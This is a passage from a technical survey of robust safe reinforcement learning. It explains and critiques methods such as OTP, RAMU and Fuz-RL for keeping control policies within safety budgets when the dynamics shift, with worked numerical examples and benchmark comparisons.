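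With an uncertainty set, the single policy that matches the coin toss can depend on the transition model, so there may be no policy that matches it under every model. The region can then have a dent. If the best policy lies inside the dent, the learner may jump from an over-budget policy to a needlessly cautious one as λ rises, without ever settling on the best one. Methods that adjust λ in this way are called Lagrangian methods. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss of strong duality as a reason to avoid them. Some researchers use them anyway, but Satheesh and colleagues note that these methods have no explicit guarantee about how much data they need.

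*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that a robust safety constraint can also make memory useful. Its example measures safety by utility instead of cost, and requires the expected utility of an episode to be at least 1. Each episode first leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives one unit of reward or a state that gives one unit of utility. Both lead to the same final state, where the learner chooses between one unit of reward and one unit of utility.

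A policy that remembers whether the first step yielded reward or utility can always choose the other at the end, so every episode yields one unit of each, whatever the transition probabilities are. If those probabilities may shift by 0.1 in either direction, a policy without memory must choose utility at the end at least 60% of the time, because the first step may yield utility with a probability of only 0.4. Its reward is lowest when the shift goes the other way and the first step yields reward with probability 0.4, so its worst-case reward is only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Without the uncertainty, its reward would be 1, the same as for the policy with memory.

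Ganguly and Ghosh solve this by adding the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can depend on how much it still has to achieve. Their algorithm draws many next states for every state, action and time step, estimates the nominal probabilities, and works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it finds the action probabilities that maximize the worst-case reward while still meeting the constraint in the worst case.

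This needs a generative model. The number of samples grows with

number of states × number of actions × H⁵ / ε²

where H is the length of an episode and ε is the allowed error in both reward and constraint. With 10 states, 2 actions, episodes of 10 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, the expression comes to 200 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound may be far above what the algorithm needs in practice, but it doesn't show that the method is affordable on a physical machine.

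Other recent algorithms keep the original state and avoid λ. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* follows an older approach that improves the reward only while the policy meets every constraint, and otherwise updates the policy to reduce the violation. Satheesh and colleagues describe a method by Kitamura and colleagues that finds the best achievable objective by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. This search can fail when worst-case value estimates are noisy, as they always are when computed from a limited number of real transitions.

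The algorithm that Satheesh and colleagues propose takes all its samples from the nominal environment. It limits the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted total, and its main objective is also a cost to be minimized. At each update, the policy works to reduce the larger of two numbers:

- the worst-case objective divided by a fixed constant;
- the largest worst-case overspend on any constraint, plus a small margin.

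Suppose the objective is 0.6, the constant is 10 and the margin is 0.06. The first number is then 0.06. If a constraint is over budget by 0.2, the second number is 0.26, so the policy reduces the overspend first. Once the overspend falls to zero, both numbers are 0.06 and the policy can start optimizing the objective. Without the margin, it would have started while still 0.06 over budget.

For contamination sets, the critics need only one observed next state at a time, as in Wang and Zou's method. Satheesh and colleagues also cover sets based on total variation and on the Wasserstein distance. For an allowed error ε, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ if some policy can meet the constraints by a margin, and as 1/ε⁶ otherwise. Halving ε therefore takes 16 or 64 times as much data, compared with four times for Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, which has a generative model.

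The guarantee also assumes that the system can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy and every model in the set. A robot that breaks in a fall and stays broken violates this assumption. The assumption also fails if the contamination set includes such a robot's broken state, even if the robot has never fallen in the nominal environment.

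## Perturbing recorded transitions instead of the environment

Contamination, total-variation and KL sets all protect a policy by training it as if bad outcomes were more likely. A learner can instead keep the probabilities fixed and change the outcomes. For example, if a recorded move took a robot 50 centimetres, the learner can compute the critic's target as if the robot had moved 51.

Two methods perturb the transitions in ordinary data from a single environment. Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP), from Queeney and colleagues, trains neural networks to find the most harmful small change to each recorded next state. Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU), from Queeney and Benosman, tries several random changes and gives the harmful ones more weight. Both methods use the altered copies, called virtual transitions, in the critics' targets, but the robot never carries them out.

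### A charge for moving outcomes

OTP defines its uncertainty set with a transport cost. The engineer chooses a function d(x, y), the cost of moving one unit of probability from next state x to next state y. The transport cost between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. The set U(s, a) contains every distribution within a transport cost of ε from the nominal one.

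Suppose the corridor's edge is 1 metre from the centre and the staircase is 20 metres from it, the charge is the distance in metres, and ε is 0.1. Moving probability from the centre to the edge raises the expected future cost by 10 per metre. Moving it to the staircase, where the future cost is 100, adds only 5 per metre. The worst case therefore uses the whole allowance to move probability to the edge, which raises the edge's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and makes the target 2.0. With a contamination or total-variation set of size 0.1, the target was about 11, because in those sets a move to the staircase counts as no bigger a change than a move to the edge.

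Unlike a KL set, a transport set can include next states that the nominal environment has never produced, so it still offers protection when the environment is deterministic.

The choice of d determines which changes count as small. If d is 1 for every change, the result is a total-variation set, and if d is a distance, it is a Wasserstein set. Nominal data cannot determine which environment shifts to treat as plausible, a choice that the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the central question for such methods.

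### From transition models to shifted next states

Searching through every distribution in U(s, a) would be impractical. Queeney and colleagues replace this search with one over functions g that take a recorded next state ŝ′ and return a shifted one. Their theorem states that the worst-case future cost equals

highest nominal average of V(g(ŝ′)), over all g for which the nominal average of d(ŝ′, g(ŝ′)) is at most ε

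Both averages are over the nominal environment, so a learner can estimate them from recorded transitions.

The proof uses a known result on optimal transport, which puts a price λ on each unit of transport. The worst-case future cost is then

lowest value, over λ ≥ 0, of: λε + nominal average of [highest value of V(s′) − λ × d(ŝ′, s′) over all s′]

For a given penalty on transport, the best destination for each recorded next state does not depend on the other records. These destinations define a function g, and the right penalty makes the average transport equal the allowance. The theorem assumes that V has no jumps of a certain kind, which holds for neural-network critics, and that a worst-case transport plan exists.

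The theorem is slightly too strong, as the corridor example shows. At any penalty below 10, the optimal g moves every centre outcome to the edge, which uses 0.9 metres of transport, nine times the allowance. Above 10, it moves none. At exactly 10, moving and staying are equally good, and the true worst case moves one centre outcome in nine. A function can't do this because it must treat all centre outcomes alike. To stay within the allowance it must move none of them, which gives a target of 1.0, the same as without any robustness, although the penalty formula correctly gives 2.0. The proof omits such ties. The theorem holds here if g may move each centre outcome at random, with probability 1/9.

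Any error underestimates the worst case, because a fixed function can produce only some of the distributions in the set. With a smooth critic and small shifts, each recorded next state usually has a single most damaging destination, so the problem does not arise. It can arise when a rare large shift does more damage than a constant small one.

### Percentage shifts

For states made up of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, Queeney and colleagues measure change as a percentage of the recorded movement. If s_i is coordinate i before the action, ŝ′_i its recorded value afterwards and s′_i the shifted value, the charge is

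d(ŝ′, s′) = average over i of ((s′_i − s_i)/(ŝ′_i − s_i) − 1)²

A neural network receives the state, the action and the recorded next state, and outputs a percentage change δ for each coordinate. The shifted next state is

s + (ŝ′ − s) × (1 + δ)

If a coordinate moved from 2.0 to 2.5 and δ is 2%, the movement of 0.5 becomes 0.51 and the coordinate ends at 2.51. With δ at −2%, it ends at 2.49. In both cases the penalty is 0.02², or 0.0004. The percentage means the same whether the coordinate is in metres or radians, so the engineer does not need a separate setting for each unit.

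OTP trains two of these networks, one for cost and one for reward. If a joint is close to its limit, the cost network might choose 2.51. The reward network might choose 2.49 for the same transition, because the robot then covers less ground. Both networks are smaller than the critics, with two hidden layers of 64 units instead of three of 256.

The theorem gives every state–action pair its own allowance, but the program only keeps the average squared change across the whole replay buffer within 0.02². The network can therefore make larger shifts where they do more harm and smaller ones elsewhere. Suppose the buffer holds two transitions with one coordinate each, and a 1% shift adds 3 units of future cost in the first and 1 unit in the second. The most harmful split is a shift of about 2.7% in the first and 0.9% in the second, which gives the policy less than half the intended protection in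 the second transition. Queeney and colleagues note that exceeding the allowance only adds robustness, and that clipping could enforce the allowance for each pair. But clipping only sets an upper limit, so it would not restore protection where the network shifts too little.

For stability, their program clips every δ to ±4%, which excludes some models that the theoretical set includes. For a single coordinate, a 1% chance of a 20% overshoot gives an expected squared overshoot of 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, which is just within the allowance. If the agent hits a wall only when it overshoots by more than 10%, the virtual transitions never include a collision, although the theoretical worst case does.

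### The training loop

OTP adds one step to an ordinary safe learning algorithm. After each step in the environment, the program does the following:

1. It stores the new transition, which the current policy produced in the nominal environment.
2. It draws 256 transitions from the buffer and adjusts the two perturbation networks, so that one finds shifts with a higher future cost and the other finds shifts with a lower future reward. It also adjusts a price on transport for each network to keep the average change within the allowance.
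3. It computes the cost target c(s, a) + γ × V_c(shifted next state), and the reward target in the same way with the other shift.
4. It moves the critics towards these targets and uses them to improve the policy.

In the main experiments, the policy update increases reward if the estimated cost is within budget and otherwise reduces cost, though OTP also works with methods that adjust a weight on cost. The cost estimate averages the cost critic over states in the replay buffer, whereas the budget in the original problem applies to runs from the starting states. Methods that reuse old data often make this substitution, but it is another difference between the problem in the theorem and the one the program solves.

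Each shift is small, but the effects can build up over an episode. The critic's value for the shifted next state already accounts for later harmful shifts, so the target represents a system in which every transition is slightly wrong.

### Weighting several shifted copies

RAMU uses the same formula to shift a next state, but draws the percentages at random. In the main experiments, it draws each coordinate's percentage x uniformly between −20% and 20%. Each choice of x defines a transition model in which every movement is longer or shorter by that percentage, so the random draw defines a distribution μ over altered versions of the nominal transition model.

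Where domain randomization would optimize the average over μ, RAMU uses a risk measure, which gives more weight to the models with worse results. For each recorded transition, the program draws n sets of percentages, computes a cost target for each shifted next state, and sorts the targets from highest to lowest. The target in position i gets the weight

w_i = g(i/n) − g((i − 1)/n)

where g is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at the start. Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform, which originated in insurance pricing:

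g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and η sets the degree of caution. They use n = 5 and η = 0.75. For the first weight, u = 1/5. Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, adding 0.75 gives −0.09, and Φ(−0.09) is about 0.46. The worst of the five models therefore receives about 46% of the weight instead of 20%. The calculation for cost targets of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 is as follows.

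| Position | Cost target | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 7.0 |

The ordinary mean is 5. If the same five numbers were reward targets, the program would sort them from lowest to highest, and the result would be about 3.4. At η = 0 the weights are equal, so RAMU takes the ordinary mean. If the costs follow a normal distribution across the models, the Wang transform adds η standard deviations to the mean.

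The rest of the training loop is the same as in OTP, except that the program has no perturbation networks to train.

### Why RAMU needs no adversary

Queeney and Benosman prove that their problem is equivalent to a distributionally robust one:

maximize the lowest average of R(π, p) over p drawn from β, for all β in one set, subject to the highest average of C(π, p) over p drawn from β, for all β in another set, being at most B

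Each β is a reweighted version of μ. It can make some models more likely and others less likely, but it cannot give any probability to models that have zero probability under μ. The risk measure determines how much the weights can change.

The program finds the worst β by sorting the targets, so it doesn't need to train an adversary. In the example with five models, the weights are fixed at 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, and only their assignment to the models can change. The average cost is highest when the costliest model gets the largest weight, the second costliest gets the next largest, and so on.

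OTP cannot use sorting in the same way, because its worst case is a choice among infinitely many shifts for every transition. Its networks have to find harmful shifts by gradient steps while the critics used to evaluate those shifts keep changing. If a network misses the most harmful shift, the cost target is too low. The extra networks don't seem to make OTP noticeably slower, since both papers report that training on one task with five random seeds takes about a day on a single graphics processor.

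*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirements of robust learning algorithms. Of the seven online and safe methods it compares, which do not include OTP, RAMU is the only one that needs no deliberately altered training environment, no adversarial network and no learned model of the next state.

### What the two guarantees cover

An exact solution to OTP's problem keeps the expected cost within budget under every transition model in the set. An exact solution to RAMU's problem has a weaker guarantee, because it keeps only the average cost within budget under every allowed reweighting of the models. If the five cost targets above were a policy's total costs under five equally likely models, and the budget were 7.5, RAMU would accept the policy because its weighted cost is 7.0. A worst-case rule over the same models would reject it because its cost under one of them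 is 10.

Even so, RAMU can be the more cautious of the two because its shifts are larger. Suppose a state has one coordinate, and the future cost rises by 1 for every 1% increase in that coordinate's movement. OTP with a 2% shift adds 2 to the target, while RAMU with the settings above adds 6.3 on average. With 25 coordinates that each have this effect, OTP adds 50 and RAMU only about 31, because RAMU's random percentages partly cancel out, while the OTP network can push every coordinate in its harmful direction at once. These figures follow from the two formulas, and neither paper makes the comparison. The percentages alone therefore seem a poor basis for judging the methods, especially for a robot with many joints.

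RAMU also gives some protection against a permanent change, even though it draws new percentages for every target. In the one-coordinate example, the risk measure adds 8.1 when computed exactly rather than estimated from five samples. A deployment environment that lengthened every movement by 8% would add 8, so the target would cover it. The target would not cover a permanent 15% increase, although μ includes models with shifts of up to 20%.

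### Changes that percentage shifts miss

OTP and RAMU change a coordinate's movement by a percentage, so neither can alter a coordinate that does not move. If it is 2.0 before and after the action, it stays at 2.0 under any percentage change. OTP's theoretical set also excludes any other value. Queeney and colleagues define 0/0 as 1 in the formula for d, so keeping the coordinate at 2.0 adds nothing to d, but any other value would mean dividing a nonzero number by zero, which makes d infinite.

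The missing changes could matter for safety. A robot driving straight down the corridor has a constant sideways position, so all of its virtual transitions stay on the original line. If the deployment corridor slopes to one side, the robot will drift towards the wall. Similarly, if a brake always held in training, the virtual transitions won't show it slipping. Very small movements have nearly the same problem, since a 4% change to a drift of 1 millimetre is only 0.04 millimetres. A 4% change also can't reverse a movement.

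Percentage shifts also handle changes in how often an event happens badly. Suppose a fast move in the corridor normally ends 5 centimetres from the centre line, but one in ten ends 50 centimetres from it, at the edge. OTP's 4% limit raises these distances to at most 5.2 and 52 centimetres, and RAMU's 20% limit raises them to at most 6 and 60. The robot still slips one time in ten in all of these virtual transitions. Unless the future cost changes sharply over these few centimetres, the target stays close to 1.0, while the correct target for the polished floor is 2.0.

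The theoretical OTP set hardly helps here. Turning a normal move into a slip makes the movement ten times as long, which for a single coordinate counts as (10 − 1)² = 81 against the allowance. An allowance of 0.0004 therefore lets about five moves in a million become slips. A transport set that measures changes by distance in metres can include the polished floor, as the earlier example showed, but the program would then need random shifts that occasionally move an outcome a long way.

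RAMU allows other ways to alter the recorded next state, as long as the program can sample them. For example, an engineer who expected sideways drift could add a random sideways distance instead of a percentage. OTP also accepts other charges and shift functions. These changes require some knowledge of what will differ in deployment, though both methods were designed to need little of it.

### Estimates for states outside the data

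To compute a target, the program evaluates the critic at the shifted state. The replay buffer may contain many transitions that end near 2.5 and none that end at 2.51, so the accuracy of the critic's estimate depends on how well it generalizes. Relying on that generalization is probably harmless for a small change to one coordinate in a well-covered region, but shifting several coordinates separately can produce states that do not exist.

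For example, programs often describe an angle by its sine and cosine. A turn from 0° to 30° changes the sine from 0 to 0.5 and the cosine from 1 to 0.866. If OTP lengthens the first change by 2% and shortens the second by 2%, the results are 0.51 and about 0.869. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1, but the squares of these values add up to about 1.015. No angle corresponds to the shifted state, so the critic cannot learn from the recorded data what happens there.

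The OTP cost network searches for the shifts with the highest estimated cost, so it tends to find those where the critic overestimates. RAMU does not search, but its sorting also gives overestimates more weight. If the top-ranked target is 5 too high, the weighted result is 2.3 too high, whereas a plain average would be 1.0 too high. These overestimates make a policy more cautious than necessary.

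Underestimates are more dangerous. Suppose a joint's limit is at 2.505 and no recorded transition has passed it. The true cost at 2.51 is high, but the critic has never received a high target there and may return a low value. Both methods would then treat the shift as harmless. They can extend what the critic has learned about danger to nearby transitions, but they can't supply a cost missing from the recorded data.

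### Random environments

RAMU has a further problem in environments where the same action can lead to different next states. Its definition first averages the future cost over the next states within each model, and then applies the risk measure ρ across the models:

ρ over x of [average over s′ of V(s′ shifted by x)]

The program has only one recorded next state for each transition. It applies the risk measure to shifted copies of that single state, and the averaging happens later, as the critic trains on many transitions. It therefore learns

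average over s′ of [ρ over x of V(s′ shifted by x)]

Queeney and Benosman require ρ to be convex, which means that the risk of an average is never more than the average of the risks. The second expression is therefore at least as large as the first, and the cost target can be too high, a consequence they do not discuss.

For example, a robot at position 0 moves to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the future cost is 10 + 5 × position. The only two possible models are equally likely, and they lengthen or shorten every movement by 20%. The longer movements lead to costs of 16 and 4, and the shorter ones to 14 and 6. Both models have an average cost of 10, so uncertainty about which is correct does not affect the expected cost, and the exact target is 10.

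For two models, the Wang weights are 0.77 for the larger target and 0.23 for the smaller. A record that ends at +1 gives targets of 16 and 14, with a weighted average of 15.55. One that ends at −1 gives 4 and 6, with a weighted average of 5.55. The critic learns the mean of these two averages, 10.55. This amounts to assuming that movements grow longer whenever the robot goes right and shorter whenever it goes left, which neither model allows.

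The two expressions are equal if the models rank in the same order for every next state. For example, if the walls on both sides were equally dangerous, longer movements would be worse in either direction and there would be no error. There is also no error in an environment without randomness, because each action has only one next state. All five tasks in the two papers lack randomness, so the experiments could not have revealed the problem. OTP avoids the error because its uncertainty set allows the shift to depend on the recorded next state.

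Using only five samples causes an error in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with one coordinate, the exact measure adds 8.1 to the target, but five samples add 6.3 on average because they often miss the worst models. More training does not correct this, since every new target also uses five samples. Queeney and Benosman note that the estimate becomes exact as n grows, but they saw no meaningful improvement in performance from a larger n.

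Randomness in the policy can also raise the cost target. Their formula samples one next action for each shifted state, so some targets rank high only because the policy happened to pick a high-cost action. If this noise is roughly normal and much larger than the differences between the shifts, sorting adds about half a standard deviation to the target. Averaging over several sampled actions for each state before sorting would reduce this effect.

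### Later methods

Recent methods for transport-based robustness mostly need more than single recorded transitions. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) describes an actor-critic method that uses a penalty on transport, as OTP's proof does. The method finds a separate penalty for each state-action pair from N sampled next states, so in a random environment it needs repeated samples from the same state and action. OTP avoids this by learning one penalty for each network from the whole buffer, but it gives up a separate allowance for each pair.

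*Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) covers Wasserstein, total-variation, KL and chi-squared uncertainty sets. The method fits a diffusion model, a neural network that generates random samples, to a fixed log of transitions. It is therefore not model-free, but the paper bounds the finished policy's robust return for a limited amount of data. The bounds separate the critic's errors from uncertainty about the nominal model and require the log to cover the relevant states and actions.

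Some methods rewrite recorded data to deal with other kinds of change. RSC, one of the algorithms in *RobustRLlib*, infers which parts of the state influence which others, then alters recorded experience to break misleading correlations. It might help a robot that had only seen open doors in bright light, but it is not meant to protect against a slippery floor. Researchers also use shifted next states to test finished policies. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a test in which the simulator replaces each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest estimated value. The policy then continues from that state, so the shift actually happens instead of only being used to compute a target.

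*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to RAMU. It adds random noise to the next state at ten levels of strength, estimates the average future reward and cost at each level, sorts the ten results, and combines them with weights from another neural network. Since the noise does not depend on the recorded movement, it also shifts coordinates that stood still, but it has the same strength for every coordinate, whatever the unit. For the move from 2.0 to 2.5, the weakest noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times OTP's shift of 0.01.

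The weights are supposed to reflect that several disturbances together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. To do this, Wan and colleagues use a fuzzy measure, which assigns a weight to every group of noise levels and can give a group more weight than its members have separately. If g_k is the weight of level k alone, a number κ for the strength of this interaction has to satisfy

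(1 + κg₁) × (1 + κg₂) × … × (1 + κg₁₀) = 1 + κ

But the network's output function makes the ten separate weights add up to 1, which leaves κ = 0 as the only permitted solution. With two levels, for example, the solutions are κ = 0 and κ = (1 − g₁ − g₂)/(g₁g₂), and the second is also 0 when the weights add up to 1. The weight of a group is then the sum of its members' weights, so sorting has no effect and the result is an ordinary weighted average. The weights come from training the network to match observed returns, which does not favour the worst outcomes.

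Unless the code differs from this description, Fuz-RL does not have the worst-case guarantee that Wan and colleagues prove for fuzzy measures in general. Their proof needs a measure that represents a set of distributions, including the worst ones, but ordinary weights represent only one. The noise may still make policies more robust in practice. In 36 comparisons on simulated carts and drones, versions of Fuz-RL earned more reward than RAMU in 83% and had fewer constraint violations in 53%. In separate navigation tasks, the researchers also disturbed the environment during training, so those results do not show what the method can learn from undisturbed data.

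## How the methods compare in tests, and what the tests leave out

The main comparison of RAMU and OTP with older methods dates from 2023–2024. Queeney and Benosman ran it for RAMU, and Queeney and colleagues added OTP under the same design. Methods that appear in both papers have identical numbers, so the two papers amount to one experiment without a replication.

### The shared experiment

The five tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite, a collection of simulated control problems by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The safety budget is an average of 100 unsafe steps per episode.

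The researchers trained each method for 1 million steps with five random seeds per task, producing 25 policies. They then changed one physical parameter of the simulated body and ran every policy for ten episodes at each new value.

| Simulated body | Tasks | A step is unsafe if | Parameter changed in tests | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Swing up | The cart leaves a set range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
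| Two-legged walker | Walk, run | A joint moves too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Four-legged robot | Walk, run | A joint angle is too large | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

All the methods used the same algorithm to update the policy, so any difference comes from how they handle robustness. Domain randomization trained the policy on the middle half of each test range. A second version randomized the wrong parameter (pole mass for the cart, ground friction for the walking bodies) to imitate an engineer who does not know what will change. The adversary replaced the learner's action in 5% or 10% of steps with one meant to maximize cost.

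The choice of safety limits probably made the loss of reward from robustness look smaller than it often is. For each task, Queeney and Benosman tried four levels of strictness and kept the strictest at which ordinary safe learning earned as much reward as learning without a constraint, or came closest to doing so. Safety therefore reduced reward only a little in the nominal environment. On a machine where speed and safety conflict more sharply, extra caution could reduce it more.

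### Results

In the table, "within budget" is the share of all combinations of policy and test environment in which the average cost was at most 100. Reward and cost are relative to ordinary safe learning.

| Method | Within budget | Reward | Cost | Extra access during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | None |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 | None |
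| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Parametric simulator |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Parametric simulator |
| Adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary |
| Adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Adversary |

Ordinary safe learning exceeded the safety budget in about half of the tests. OTP did so in 13%, about the same as the stronger adversary, and earned more reward than the adversary. Compared with ordinary safe learning, OTP usually earned less reward in the nominal environment but 6% more over the whole test range.

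Queeney and colleagues report that OTP's lead in safety was statistically significant against every method except the 10% adversary, but that its difference from RAMU in reward was not significant. These significance tests call for some caution because each method produced only 25 policies, and the same policy appears in many test environments. If the tests counted each appearance as a separate observation, they overstated the certainty of a difference such as 87% against 80%. The gap between 51% and 87% is much less likely to be due to chance.

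The averages also hide differences between tasks. The adversarial method had almost no safety cost on the two tasks with four-legged robots, while OTP was safer on the other three. OTP stayed within the safety budget more reliably than RAMU on four of the five tasks. The ranking could change with a different mix of robots.

Most of RAMU's improvement came from averaging over random shifts, not from its pessimism. With all shifts weighted equally, the share within budget still rose from 51% to 74%. The risk measure, which gives harmful shifts more weight, added another six points. Averaging probably helps because future cost rises steeply near a safety limit. Suppose the future cost is 0 below the limit and 10 above it, and a recorded next state is just below. If four in ten shifts cross the limit, the average target is 4 instead of 0, so the policy learns to keep some distance even though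 the shifts are as likely to help as to harm.

Training with the adversary led to the highest total cost during training, because the total includes the adversary's interventions. This was true even on the four-legged tasks where its policies were later the safest. OTP had the lowest training cost. Its cost critic predicts slightly worse outcomes than the robot actually encounters, which presumably made the policy careful during training as well.

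Queeney and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different update rule, which adjusts a weight on cost. With this rule, ordinary safe learning stayed within budget in 62% of tests, and OTP did so in 92%. OTP's benefit therefore does not depend on one particular safe learning algorithm.

### What the comparison supports

The experiment shows that changing only the critics' targets can make a policy considerably safer under conditions absent from the training data. It also shows that a simulator helps little if the engineer randomizes the wrong parameter. On the pole task, randomizing the pole's mass led to more violations than training in one environment did.

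The 87% depends on which test values the researchers picked, with each value counted equally, so it is not the probability that an OTP policy will be safe on a real machine. Adding more environments close to the nominal one would raise the figure for every method, while a wider range would probably lower it. Each test also changed only one parameter, in a simulator with deterministic dynamics.

OTP's formal guarantee does not explain the result either, because most of the tested pole lengths are outside the range it covers. In a simplified model, where a uniform pole swings about a fixed pivot, gravity gives the pole an angular acceleration inversely proportional to its length. A pole that is 25% longer gains speed 20% more slowly, and one that is 25% shorter gains it 33% faster. OTP changes each recorded movement by at most 4%, which for this coordinate matches poles about 0.96 to 1.04 times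 the original length. RAMU's 20% limit matches poles about 0.83 to 1.25 times the original length. OTP was still safer than the adversary on this task. Its policies may have been safe because shifts in every coordinate made them cautious in general.

A simpler kind of caution might have worked as well. An engineer could train an ordinary safe learner with a budget of 50 and deploy it where the budget is 100. Neither paper includes that comparison. A smaller budget was not enough on As and colleagues' race car, but nobody seems to have tried it on the five tasks here.

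The table leaves out methods that use a simulator more cautiously than domain randomization does, such as EPOpt and SPiDR, so it also doesn't show that training in one environment is as good as training in many.

### Later tests by other teams

Wan and colleagues compared RAMU with their own method, Fuz-RL, on four simulated tasks. A cart had to balance a pole or follow a path, and a drone had to hover or follow a path. The researchers also tested three other safe learning algorithms without Fuz-RL's additions: PPO-Lagrangian and CUP, which constrain the average cost, and CPPO, which limits the risk of very bad outcomes. The table gives each method's rate of constraint violations when they randomly changed physical parameters such as pole length and drone mass.

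| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP | CPPO | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, balance | 27% | 30% | 31% | 20% |
| Cart, follow a path | 21% | 18% | 32% | 14% |
| Drone, hover | 28% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| Drone, follow a path | 58% | 12% | 73% | 31% |

RAMU was the safest of the four methods with the cart. With the drone, CUP had fewer violations than RAMU, although CUP has no protection against changed physics. CUP also earned more reward on the path-following task, 152 compared with RAMU's 123. The choice of safe learning algorithm can therefore matter more than the robust critic.

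RAMU did worse against sudden pushes on the controls. On the hovering task it broke the constraint 59% of the time, the highest rate of the four methods, and earned about half as much reward as the others. These pushes add a fixed amount to the action for 80 steps and then fade, which is very different from a percentage change in each movement. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a team has less reason to tune a competitor's method well. The results also varied a lot between runs. For example, RAMU's 31% on the drone's path-following task has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

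For the RobustRLlib benchmark, Chen and colleagues rebuilt RAMU on another learning algorithm and compared it with SPiDR, domain randomization, an observation adversary and ordinary learning. The tests used simulations of a humanoid robot and an arm that opens a drawer. On the drawer task, domain randomization performed as well as SPiDR, but none of its episodes stayed within the budget for joint limits, compared with 84% of SPiDR's. On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright only about a quarter of the time when their commands reached the motors late. Chen and colleagues conclude that only RAMU and SPiDR combined good performance with safety in both tasks, and that SPiDR was better than RAMU.

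The benchmark's wider results suggest that tests of one parameter at a time are too easy. Across 220 test conditions, robust methods as a group beat ordinary ones by 10.3 points on a normalized score when the changes were mild, but by only 5.1 when they were severe. That part of the benchmark did not include RAMU. When the strongest online method and the strongest method for learning from fixed logs faced several kinds of change together, each fell below half of its nominal score. In the locomotion test, delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds.

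A method's stated purpose only partly predicted where it would do best. Methods designed for changed physics did best when the physics changed, both among those that learn online and those that learn from fixed logs. But domain randomization also did best when commands reached the motors late, and a method designed for false sensor readings also did best against disturbed actions. The ranking also depended on the task and the exact disturbance.

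Neither team tested OTP, and there appears to be no independent replication of its results. No published trial appears to have had a physical machine learn from its own data with RAMU or OTP, although a small one could have escaped notice. The closest is As and colleagues' test of RAMU on a four-legged robot, in which the robot mostly fell. That policy had trained in a simulator, so the trial does not cover the case RAMU was designed for, where the nominal environment is the machine itself. Herremans and colleagues tested their learned pessimistic model only in simulation.

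### Choosing the size of the perturbation

RAMU and OTP both need a number that sets how far to shift the recorded next states. To choose it for RAMU, Queeney and Benosman tried average shifts of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on the two running tasks and compared the resulting policies across the altered test environments. Policies trained with larger shifts were more reliably safe but earned less reward. Queeney and Benosman kept 10% because those policies were safe in most tests without a noticeable loss of reward.

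An engineer with one machine can't make this comparison because it requires altered environments. The sweep also used two of the five tasks in the final results, so RAMU's 80% may slightly overstate its performance. Queeney and colleagues don't explain how they chose 2% for OTP. Both papers acknowledge that the user has to specify the size. Queeney and Benosman call RAMU's setting easy to tune because a percentage means the same for every coordinate, but the user still needs a way to tell whether a setting is good.

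An engineer can train policies with several sizes and measure how much reward each one gives up in the nominal environment, but not how much safety it adds in other environments. Figures from the OTP paper show that safety in the nominal environment is a poor substitute for that missing measurement.

| Update rule | Method | Within budget during training | Within budget in altered environments |
|---|---|---|---|
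| Switches between reward and cost | Ordinary | 97% | 51% |
| Switches between reward and cost | OTP | 98% | 87% |
| Adjusts a weight on cost | Ordinary | 85% | 62% |
| Adjusts a weight on cost | OTP | 91% | 92% |

A reader with only the training figures could not have predicted the test results. With the first update rule, the two methods were almost equally safe during training but differed widely in safety in the tests. Of the two ordinary learners, the one that exceeded the budget more often in training was safer in the tests. The training figures include early policies, so they are an imperfect measure of the finished policy.

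### Why more data do not settle it

A standard statistical way to size an uncertainty set is to include every model consistent with the data. This set covers estimation error and shrinks as the data accumulate, but the difference between the nominal and deployment environments stays the same.

In the corridor, suppose a tenth of the recorded fast runs end at the edge. After 30 runs, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the edge probability is about 0.21, so the interval happens to include 0.2, the probability on the polished floor. The upper end falls to about 0.12 after 1,000 runs and about 0.106 after 10,000. A learner that used this interval as its uncertainty set would lose its protection against the polished floor as it collected more data from the old floor.

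The set has to cover both kinds of error. For a distance such as total variation,

distance from estimate to deployment ≤ distance from estimate to nominal + distance from nominal to deployment

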